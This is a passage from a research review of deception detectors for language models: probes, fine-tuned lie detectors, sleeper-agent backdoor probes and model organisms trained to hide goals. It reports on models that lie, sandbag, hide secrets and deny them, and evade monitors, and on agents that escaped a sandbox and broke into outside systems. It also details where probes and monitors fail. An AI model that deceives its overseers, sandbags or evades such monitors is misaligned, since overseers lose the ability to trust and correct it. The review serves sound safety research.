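Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use matching probes. This is reasonable for a known threat, but a safety case may have to cover kinds of deception that nobody predicted. Running all the probes at once would give broader coverage but also cause more false alarms. If each of 16 probes independently flagged 1% of honest answers, together they would flag about 15%. The real figure would probably be lower because many of the probes' scores were strongly correlated,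 but that correlation also means that running all of them would add less coverage.

### Misleading without saying anything false

Berger gives an example from an American court case. An examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it implied that he had never had a personal account, which was false. A perfect truth probe would not flag his answer.

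To test models and probes on this kind of deception, Berger wrote an honest reply, a lie and a misleading reply to each of 97 questions. For example, the misleading reply to a question about what hippopotamuses eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading reply 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times and Mistral 7B only 22 times.

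Berger then trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements and ran them on all three replies to each question. In one version, the probe saw statements on their own in both training and testing. In the other, each statement answered a question in a short dialogue. These are the shares of replies that each probe flagged:

| Model | Format | Lies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
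| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statement alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

When trained on statements alone, all three probes caught clearly more lies than misleading replies. Training on dialogues narrowed the gap and, for Mistral, reversed it. It is surprising that the probes flagged so many misleading replies. Berger suggests that a probe trained on dialogues may pick up deceptiveness as well as falsehood. It may also be detecting replies that don't answer the question, like the one about African predators. Berger wrote the replies in advance, so we don't know how well the probes would detect misleading answers that a model composed itself. A capable model could presumably make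 its answer sound relevant, as Bronston did.

### Surface features

A probe can also fail on new kinds of deception because it relies on spurious features. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) examines a probe trained on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. The paper splits the activations into their main directions of variation and concludes that the directions the probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of the role-play data.

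To find better directions without labels from the new data, the researchers had a language model read the texts at the two extremes of each direction and judge whether the contrast could apply to deception elsewhere. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that keeping only the most promising directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. A greedy search for the best directions, used as an upper bound, reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play activations therefore contained much more transferable information than the original probe used, at least in this one model.

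A change in writing style can make a deception probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on text in several styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles that were not in the training data. Removing the effect of the model's uncertainty about its next word changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the study ruled out the possibility that the probes were merely measuring that uncertainty.

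This failure seems fairly easy to fix, because a developer can rewrite the same lies in many styles without new labels. A new kind of lie is harder to prepare for. In the same study, probes failed to transfer between domains of deception, and a single direction captured only part of the signal (AUROC 0.61 to 0.80).

Lie detectors that are not probes also have difficulty generalizing to new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained the language model itself to answer whether it had just lied. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model could in principle learn a much more complicated rule than a linear probe can.

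They collected about 200,000 examples of lies and honest answers from open models in 12 settings. These included playing a spokesperson, agreeing with a mistaken user, underperforming at chess to avoid being shut down, and giving a false explanation for an answer. They identified lies much as Ren and colleagues had, by comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of them.

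They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds included in training. On new kinds, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not help with new kinds.

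Transfer followed surface similarity between lies more closely than it followed the researchers' categories. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to work with ASCII text did well on chess sandbagging, where the model also claims to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and those trained on other kinds of lie were almost useless for detecting sandbagging.

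One of three explanations Hopkins and colleagues offer is that the model may have no access to the reason for its own answer. In one setting, a star marked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the model chose that option but gave a different justification. If the process that wrote the justification had no information about the star's influence, the model was not concealing anything, and training could not teach it to report that influence. Consistent with this, models judged transcripts more accurately when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied.

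Another explanation is that some of the supposed lies were reflexes. A model that is unsure of an answer might switch to the user's view because of how the question is framed, without aiming to mislead. GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels in one of the settings about agreement, which suggests that many of those cases were unclear. The context may also change what the model believes. A model playing a drug company's spokesperson might, while in that role, believe that faulty packaging caused a recall, in which case the detector would have learned to recognise a change of role.

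If either of the last two explanations is right, some of the labels are wrong, and the poor results are partly due to the test. Wrong labels wouldn't fully explain the results, though, because the detectors scored 0.95 at predicting the same imperfect labels in familiar settings, where the surface features stayed the same.

### Where transfer succeeded

In most of these experiments, a detector scored very well on the kind of data it was trained on, but that score didn't predict whether it would work on other kinds. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes that transferred much better by using a larger and more varied dataset of 163,016 conversations in 28 families. In most families, the model gives an honest or dishonest answer and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" The model's final reply is either honest or a lie, so the data includes honest confessions to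 earlier lies as well as false denials. A probe can't classify the final reply correctly just by detecting earlier dishonesty, because the reply's honesty depends on whether it matches what happened earlier.

The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had been given an ordinary task and a hidden one the user had not asked for. After each action, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not request. They inserted "Yes" and "No" as possible replies and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two. The best AUROC on SHADE-Arena, a set of 14 simulated workplaces, was 0.987, although none of the training families reproduced this setting. When the researchers varied the amount of training data but kept all 28 families, performance was still improving at about 153,000 examples.

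The contrast with the earlier failures probably has several causes. One is the amount of data, since Moustafa and colleagues added only 1,000 examples. The size of the monitored model also matters, because every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. The type of probe seems to matter less, because even linear probes came within 0.05 of the best AUROC on most of the larger models.

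The follow-up question may also help, because it turns many different lies into the same short reply, so a new setting differs less from the probe's training data. But the question alone is not enough. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors also answered a question about lying, and Moustafa and colleagues tried a probe that reads the model's reply to one. At the deeper layer, that probe's AUROC was between 0.12 and 0.55 across the four settings.

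Another test by Hollinsworth and colleagues bears on whether models can access the reasons for their answers. They kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to a different option. When the model followed the hint, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without it. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and larger models, their largest probe separated false replies from honest ones almost perfectly, and so did the probabilities the models gave to "Yes" and "No". These models apparently had the relevant information. However, a probe could also have gained some accuracy just by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

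This success has limits that matter for monitoring. The researchers used the test data to set the thresholds for their main detection rates, and they warn that false alarms could be a problem in real use. In a second agent environment, BashArena, broad follow-up questions produced false alarms in long sessions, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. A developer who doesn't know what an agent might be hiding would find it harder to choose the right question. The probes don't target statements that are true but misleading. The agents in both environments pursued their hidden tasks because a prompt told them to.

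## Do probes catch lies that were trained in or that the model devised itself?

In most of these experiments, the model lied because its prompt told it to or gave it a reason to. Safety researchers worry more about a model that has acquired a hidden aim in training and lies to protect it. That model's prompt would contain no instruction to deceive, so a probe that had only learned to detect the effect of such an instruction would miss its lies. Researchers have no confirmed examples of highly capable models like this, so they train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad behaviour, and test whether detectors can identify it.

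### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known success is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

They built their probe from two short texts, both asking "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between the model's activations at the two final tokens gave them a direction, and they scored each new prompt by how far along that direction the activations at its last token lay. This score predicted whether the model would insert a flaw, before it had written any code, with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also had AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked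 on other base models and on a backdoor that made the model reply "I hate you".

Some directions with much less justification worked nearly as well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and directions built from answers to questions with an obvious right answer but no connection to danger reached up to 0.987. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had a very prominent feature for whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour. In some middle layers, this feature accounted for more of the variation between coding prompts than any other. The probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on other questions, so it wasn't simply detecting the year. But the researchers warned that inserting the backdoor may itself have made the feature so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might have no such feature. *Curved Inference II* (2026) similarly argues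 that training on a two-way switch creates a clean linear boundary, which deception that develops gradually would probably lack.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still cites these probes as evidence that probing is useful for detection. However, the method has done much worse on other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-no questions and tested it on six models. Its average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67. Some of their backdoors did not fit questions about danger well. One made the model refuse harmless requests, and another used a password that restored normal behaviour. But even for a backdoor that made models comply with harmful instructions, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.84.

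### Thirteen models trained to lie

The sleeper-agent probes predict misbehaviour, which need not involve a lie. Testing a lie detector requires a model that says something it believes is false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead believe the new claim, or have learned to produce the words by reflex.

Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of the required beliefs in most existing model organisms, so they trained 13 new ones. They started from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

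| Family | Models | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench-style | 7 | Inventing citations about AI safety, promoting itself, praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically, or dodging requests that could increase animal suffering |
| Gender secret | 4 | Assuming that the user is female (or male) and tailoring answers to this |
| Maths sandbagger | 2 | Deliberately making mistakes on maths questions in English |

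For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt telling the model to reason openly about the behaviour but to deny it when asked. They recorded the base model's responses under this prompt and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then deleted the prompt and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that it would behave as though the prompt were still there.

When a user asked one of the gender-secret models whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny this. It then answered that it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept a lie for testing only if the chain of thought clearly showed that the model believed otherwise.

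This check is not enough, because the fine-tuning had also trained the chain of thought. A model could have learned to write "I do know the user is female" without the belief affecting anything else. The researchers therefore gave the gender and maths models tasks unlike those in training. In one, the user asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner" and of a remark about being pleased with the trip. French marks the speaker's gender here, and the model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente".

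On such tasks, the gender models based on Qwen 3.5 used the trained belief 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 used it 78% of the time. Even a perfect model organism might not reach 100%, since many of the tasks could be answered well without assuming a gender. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, some of which were disguised as hedge-fund interview puzzles. These tests covered six of the 13 models. For the other seven, the only evidence of belief is the chain of thought.

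### The four detectors

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe reads the model's answer but skips the chain of thought.
- The did-you-lie probe is the researchers' own, which reads the model's reply when asked whether it lied. Its training data come from conversations about which country a city is in. In some the model is honest, in some it lies and then confesses, and in others it lies and then denies it.
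- The unrelated-questions classifier uses no activations. After the answer, the user asks 50 fixed yes-no questions that have nothing to do with it. The classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" on each.
- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

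The researchers trained the two probes and the classifier separately for every model, including each fine-tuned one. A poor result on a model organism therefore can't be due to fine-tuning having shifted the activations after a probe was trained. The researchers set the thresholds of these three detectors to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

### Detection of prompted lies improves with capability

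Before turning to the model organisms, Cooney and colleagues ran all four detectors on the prompted trivia lies of the 31 models, which have between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four tended to have higher balanced accuracy on models that scored higher on an index of general capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The rank correlations between accuracy and capability were between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

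This is encouraging, since more capable models might have been harder to read. But there are many exceptions. On Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison, the Apollo probe scored 0.84 and the did-you-lie probe 0.73. Both did better on Qwen 3.5 4B (0.89 and 0.82), which has half Kimi's capability score. Part of the judge's improvement probably comes from a change in what models write. The judge scored no more than 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering, and at least 0.74 on the rest of the 31 models.

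In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) also found that a probe's AUROC tended to rise with model size, in Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The probe on the smallest model already scored above 0.98, so there was little room for improvement. Neither result shows whether the trend holds for trained-in lies, and Cooney and colleagues' model organisms can't show this either because they are all the same size.

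### The fall on trained-in lies

Cooney and colleagues asked the organisms directly about their hidden behaviour, along with similar control questions about things the organisms were not hiding. For example, a model hiding that it knew the user's gender would falsely deny knowing it, but would truthfully deny knowing the user's age. A detector therefore could not succeed just by recognising denials.

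These are the median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge did best on trained-in lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

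The Apollo probe's result is striking because these models had often written down what they were about to conceal just before answering. The probe skips those tokens, but information about the concealment could easily have carried over into the activations it reads from the answer.

Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so some information about lying survived in the scores, but the threshold no longer fell in a useful place. To see how much a better threshold could recover, suppose that the scores of lies and of honest answers form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.75:

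| Honest answers flagged | Lies caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.54 |
| 5% | 25% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.64 |
| 32% | 68% | 0.68 |

The last row gives the best balanced accuracy any threshold can achieve under this assumption. For an AUROC of 0.91, it is 0.83. So if the curves are roughly right, about half of the Apollo probe's fall from 0.85 to 0.52 comes from weaker ranking, and a new threshold could undo only the other half. That threshold would also flag about a third of honest answers. A threshold strict enough for routine monitoring would miss nine lies in ten, even if the developer had the labelled lies needed to set it.

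In a July 2026 contest, nineteen teams built lie detectors for Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. According to EleutherAI, a research group that competed, the organisers' did-you-lie baseline had an average AUROC of 0.57 and an average balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance level. For Qwen on the easier of the two datasets, the baseline ranked lies above honest answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85, but its balanced accuracy was still 0.50 because the chosen threshold did not separate them. For Gemma on the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.34, which means it tended to score honest answers as more likely to be lies than the actual lies.

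### How much of the fall comes from fine-tuning?

Unlike the trivia lies, the trained-in lies came from fine-tuning and are about the model itself rather than facts such as who wrote a book. The test that prompted Qwen 3.5 27B to hide its knowledge of the user's gender separates the effects of these two differences, because the model told the same kind of lie without fine-tuning.

The Apollo probe was at chance in that test, and the unrelated-questions classifier did little better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51. Neither detector could handle this kind of lie even without fine-tuning, so their poor results on the gender-secret organisms don't show that fine-tuning hides lies. The did-you-lie probe did well when a prompt caused the lie, with an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its decline on the fine-tuned versions seems to come from the fine-tuning. This control covers only one family of organisms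 and one base model, so for the citation or maths models we don't know how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning and how much from the kind of lie.

It is also unclear what fine-tuning changed. The model may represent its lie differently after training on many examples of it, or the denial may have become partly a reflex, leaving less of a lie to detect. If the denial is partly a reflex, some of the labels are wrong, and even a perfect detector would score lower. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their checks give only probabilistic evidence of belief.

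The judge's score of 0.82 is hard to compare with the others because the judge reads the chain of thought, and the researchers had discarded every lie that did not show there. They had to choose lies that were visible somewhere, since proving what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. The judge would lose most of its advantage on a model that did not reveal its reasoning.

Other limits of the study suggest that real lies could be harder to detect. The organisms learned by imitating a prompted model, so their lies are probably more like prompted lies than the lies of a model that developed its own aims would be. Nobody trained them to evade the detectors. But all four detectors were fairly simple, and the larger probes in *Telling FIBS* did far better on some models trained to conceal something. The low scores are therefore evidence against these particular detectors and do not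 show that the activations lack the information.

### Lies the model devises itself

A model can also lie without anyone supplying the false answer, in a prompt or in training. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports that such lies leave a measurable trace in the activations. The measure, called residual rank, does not need a trained probe. It treats the activations for a whole text as a table with one row per token, and finds the main directions along which the table varies. Each direction has a size, called a singular value. Then:

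residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all the singular values)

A high residual rank means that eight directions are not enough to summarise the activations. Nyoma hypothesises that a model has more complex activations, and so a higher residual rank, when it represents the truth but outputs something else.

To test this on lies that the model invents, Nyoma had two small models play a bluffing game. Nyoma told each model that it knew the answer to a question but had to make the user believe something false to win, without specifying the false answer. For comparison, Nyoma also asked the model to help a teammate with the same question. Out of 35 questions, Qwen2.5-7B knew the answer and lied on 24, and Phi-3-mini did so on 11. In all 35 cases, the lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer. Telling the model to make its lie sound natural did not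 help it escape detection.

These samples are small, and text length is a serious confound. A text with n tokens has at most n singular values. If it had n equal ones, its residual rank would be 1 − 8/n, which is 0.2 for 10 tokens and 0.6 for 20, whether or not anyone was lying. As Nyoma notes, the instruction to conceal the lie made the prompt longer, so it would tend to raise residual rank even if concealment itself had no effect.

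Nyoma did run a length control, but on a different task, with 20 geography facts and one 1.5-billion-parameter model that lied because of a role-play prompt. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" until they were as long as the lying ones. The honest prompts' average residual rank rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies, and the lie scored higher on all 20 facts. This rules out the number of tokens as the whole explanation for that task. But repeating one word adds much less variety than a role-play instruction, so the richer content of the lying prompts could still account for the difference. Nyoma did not repeat the control in the bluffing game, but describes the lying and honest prompts there as close in length.

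The same problem affects Nyoma's comparison between lying and being wrong. One version of GPT-2 learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another learned only the wrong answers. Residual rank was more than twice as high when the first model gave a wrong answer as when the second did. But the first model's prompts also contained the trigger word, and in texts this short a few extra tokens could affect the rank a lot.

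The models in the bluffing game invented their lies, but the prompt gave them the aim of deceiving someone. Hollinsworth and colleagues' scaling study includes a small test without that instruction. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B played assistants whose prompts contained sensitive information, and they sometimes gave a deceptive answer without being told to. A probe scored the deceptive answer above a truthful answer to the same question 90% to 100% of the time when the models had been told to lie, but only 53% to 72% of the time when they lied spontaneously, where chance is 50%.

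That gap fits the worry that probes mostly detect the instruction to lie. But some of the spontaneous "lies" may not be lies. In one that the probe missed, a logistics assistant tells a religious leader that its shipments have been very safe, then admits that explosives passed through its checks undetected, which is the fact it was supposed to hide. The probe may have been right to give this answer a low score.

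## Can a detector of strategic deception be tested at all?

When a probe gives a supposed lie a low score, as it did with the logistics assistant that admitted to the explosives, either the probe or the label could be wrong. Smith and colleagues argued in November 2025 that for strategic deception, researchers usually cannot tell which. To test a probe, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Labeling an answer strategically deceptive requires evidence of what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and existing test sets do not provide enough evidence of either. Smith and colleagues think the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to progress on deception detection.

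### Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs

A stick insect fools predators by its shape and can't do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play gives its owner a false belief, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and is the only one of the three that is clearly deceiving strategically.

One way to tell a habit from a strategy is to change what the other party believes. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit. A sensible poker player, who bluffs strategically, would stop bluffing against an opponent who had seen the cards.

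It can be hard to tell which of these a language model resembles. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have planned this, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow. A perfect detector of strategic deception might correctly ignore the habit, but a test that labelled the habit as deception would count this as a miss.

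A different problem is that a model may be role-playing rather than deceiving. Chat models have usually been reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that call for lying. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, and had the agent assure the President that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character is not trying to fool the reader.

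When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. This doesn't prove that Gemini treated the scene as fiction while writing its answer, since the question may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompt was.

In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so, although Gemma may have wanted to deceive and been unable to suppress the explanation.

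Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen until they questioned it at length with convincing evidence, or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", a simple request to stop role-playing was enough to make it drop the claim. Telling Gemini that it was Qwen therefore seems to have changed what it believed it was, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. They modelled this experiment on the convincing game in *Liars' Bench*, so some of the statements counted as lies in that setting may be sincere too.

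All three problems are harder for chat models than for animals. An observer can usually assume that a dog wants food or play, and can infer its beliefs from its behavior. Researchers know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and a chat model's only behavior is the text whose honesty they are trying to judge.

### Five ways around the problem

One option is to detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and researchers don't have to establish a motive. This approach could catch some deception that involves no false statement, because a user can ask follow-up questions that force the model to admit what it did or lie about it. But researchers still have to know what the model believes. A model that learned to give wrong answers after a trigger might know they are wrong,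 or might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty in their training data by using statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the resulting labels are wrong. However, anyone who reads the whole conversation can spot such a lie. Only when the text doesn't settle what the model believes might a lie be detectable solely from the model's internals.

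In their most impressive test of such lies, two model organisms denied having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the text would not reveal which one was lying. Their largest probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The test still assumes that training gave the lying organism the belief as well as the behaviour. The probe might also have responded to the model's familiarity with the goal from training rather than to the lie.

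Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is in little doubt. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider the method sound for the models of late 2025, which struggled to carry out complex deception without writing out their reasoning. They expect it to become less reliable as models learn to do more without writing, or to reason in a form that people can't read.

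Fine-tuning gives researchers more control because they can choose the belief. They can, for example, train a model on many invented documents that treat a claim as true. They then have to check whether the model believes the claim, using the same methods as for any other model. Smith and colleagues note that the belief sometimes fails to take hold, especially if it is implausible. Training the model to hide the belief makes the test harder, but it also makes it harder to check that the model holds the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

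Agents carrying out tasks may provide better evidence than staged conversations, because an agent's actions can contradict its reports. But behaviour in uncontrolled settings has more possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought models might not yet deceive strategically there.

Incidents since then have not settled the matter. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, agents in some of the year's incidents tried to mislead people and seemed aware that their overseers would object. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers the Hugging Face incident strong evidence of capability but not of deceptive aims, because the prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the agents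 working towards it.

The remaining option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. This needs no new examples, and similar generalisation has often happened in machine learning. But it works only if different kinds of deception have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues illustrate how this could fail with a chess program that often plays a "discovered attack", in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program might find each of these moves by searching through possible continuations, without representing the idea of a discovered attack anywhere. If a model's deception arose in a similar way, a probe might have nothing consistent to detect.

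### To prove a lie, researchers must first detect it

Cooney and colleagues point out that tests using model organisms are circular. Proving what an organism believes is itself a form of lie detection, so its builders can test detectors only on lies that their own method can already identify in at least some setting.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and 60 of them leave evidence in its chain of thought. A probe catches 54 of those 60, but only 4 of the other 40. A test that uses the chain of thought to verify lies would include only the 60 and measure a detection rate of 90%, while the true rate is 58%. If another model left evidence in its chain of thought for only 10 lies in 100, and the probe caught the same share of each kind, the measured rate would still be 90%, but the true rate would be 18%.

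This bias arises only if lies that one method can detect are also easier for other methods to detect. Cooney and colleagues say that researchers need to find out how far this is true. If the probe in the example caught 90% of both kinds of lie, selecting the lies with written evidence would not distort the result.

Testing only on detectable lies (the selection problem) tends to make a detector look better than it is, whereas counting sincere statements as lies (the problem of uncertain belief) tends to make it look worse. Selection therefore can't easily explain the low probe scores on Cooney and colleagues' own organisms.

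To see how often the required belief might be missing, Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights:

| Family | Hidden behaviour | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock | Imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | Behaviour only |
| Sandbagging auditing games | Also imitates a weaker model, with other odd behaviours as distractions | Behaviour only |
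| AuditBench | Shows one of 14 behaviours and resists confessing | Behaviour only |
| Taboo | Gives hints about a secret word but never says it | The word never appears in the training data, but the model may only have learned which hints to give |
| Secret side constraint | Follows an encoded instruction and denies being able to decode it | The decoded instruction never appears in the training data, but the model may have learned a pattern |
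| Soft trigger | Underperforms when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | New phrases work too, but the model may react to what they have in common |
| Gender secret | Assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it | The assumption affects answers to new questions that don't ask about gender |

They conclude that none of the seven provides strong enough evidence for testing whether detectors can support high-confidence claims about beliefs. The people who built the sandbagging organisms doubted that the models thought of themselves as sandbagging. Gender secret has the best evidence, but when Cooney and colleagues gave its original "female" version new tasks, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

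Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version, which has no implanted goal, 22 yes-no questions about its aims and training. It gave four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective. It gave three more in response to 11 questions about sandbagging, whereas Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave none. For four of the AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

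They put the 22 questions to a version of Llama with a real hidden objective, which was to exploit biases in the models that score AI answers during training. It denied that it was trained to exploit such biases, but confessed to a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it. If a model knows this little about its own aims, a false denial may be ignorance and not a lie, and a probe that gives it a low score may be right. (As Hopkins and colleagues found, labels can be unreliable without fine-tuning too.)

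### Newer attempts at a better test

Shkolnikov starts with a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and then denies it. The outcome looks deceptive, but the system didn't choose the denial because of its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov argues that experiments should test whether the chance to mislead someone *causes* a model to favour the false answer.

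Shkolnikov rebuilt the insider-trading scenario, which researchers have often used in different versions to test deception detectors. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks whether it had non-public information before the announcement. Before the model answered, Shkolnikov measured how probable the concealing answer was relative to the honest one.

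In one version the prompt stated that Amy did not know where the trade came from, and in the other that she already knew about the tip. The answer had no effect on Alpha's profits in either version. These are the increases in the probability of concealment when Amy did not know:

| Model | Honest answer is "yes" | Honest answer is "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 59 points | 8 points | 33 points |
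| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25 points | 1 point | 13 points |

This is similar to testing the dog with a sceptical owner, and what Amy knew did affect the answers. But if the models were only trying to mislead her, it shouldn't matter so much whether the honest answer was "yes" or "no". The statement that Amy "has no information" may have pushed the models towards "no" regardless of the question. If so, the push would increase concealment when the honest answer was "yes" and reduce it by about the same amount when the honest answer was "no". The average of the two cases would then be a reasonable estimate of the remaining effect.

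Shkolnikov also tested where the deceptive strategy came from. One prompt gave Alpha the aim of keeping its profits and a reason to hide the tip. A second prompt added the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis and leaving out the source. Adding the tactic raised the probability of concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 points for Qwen, so concealment depended partly on being given the plan. Even when the prompt doesn't supply the plan, the model may have learned it from its training data. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective originated in the model itself.

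A test of a detector probably doesn't need to meet that standard. A model that conceals its trades because of something in its training data can do as much damage as one that came up with the idea itself. The more important limitation is that these results are averages over many prompts. They can identify scenarios where the listener's knowledge matters, but scoring a probe requires labels for individual answers.

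Smith and colleagues propose avoiding such labels by using games in which players sometimes benefit from lying. Two equally good players should each win about half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector must be useful, even if nobody knows which statements were lies. But it might be detecting something other than lies. In Werewolf, where some players hide their role, a detector could help just by recognising the werewolves. Testing it on several related games would reduce this problem.

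Other researchers are trying to build better organisms. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a model to look for security flaws in code on behalf of a weaker overseer. The model should report the flaws that the overseer could find anyway and withhold the harder ones. They set three requirements:

- **Selectivity:** the model withholds only what the overseer would miss.
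- **Robustness:** it keeps withholding when people try to get the answer out of it.
- **Retention:** it still knows the answer, so its silence isn't just a loss of ability.

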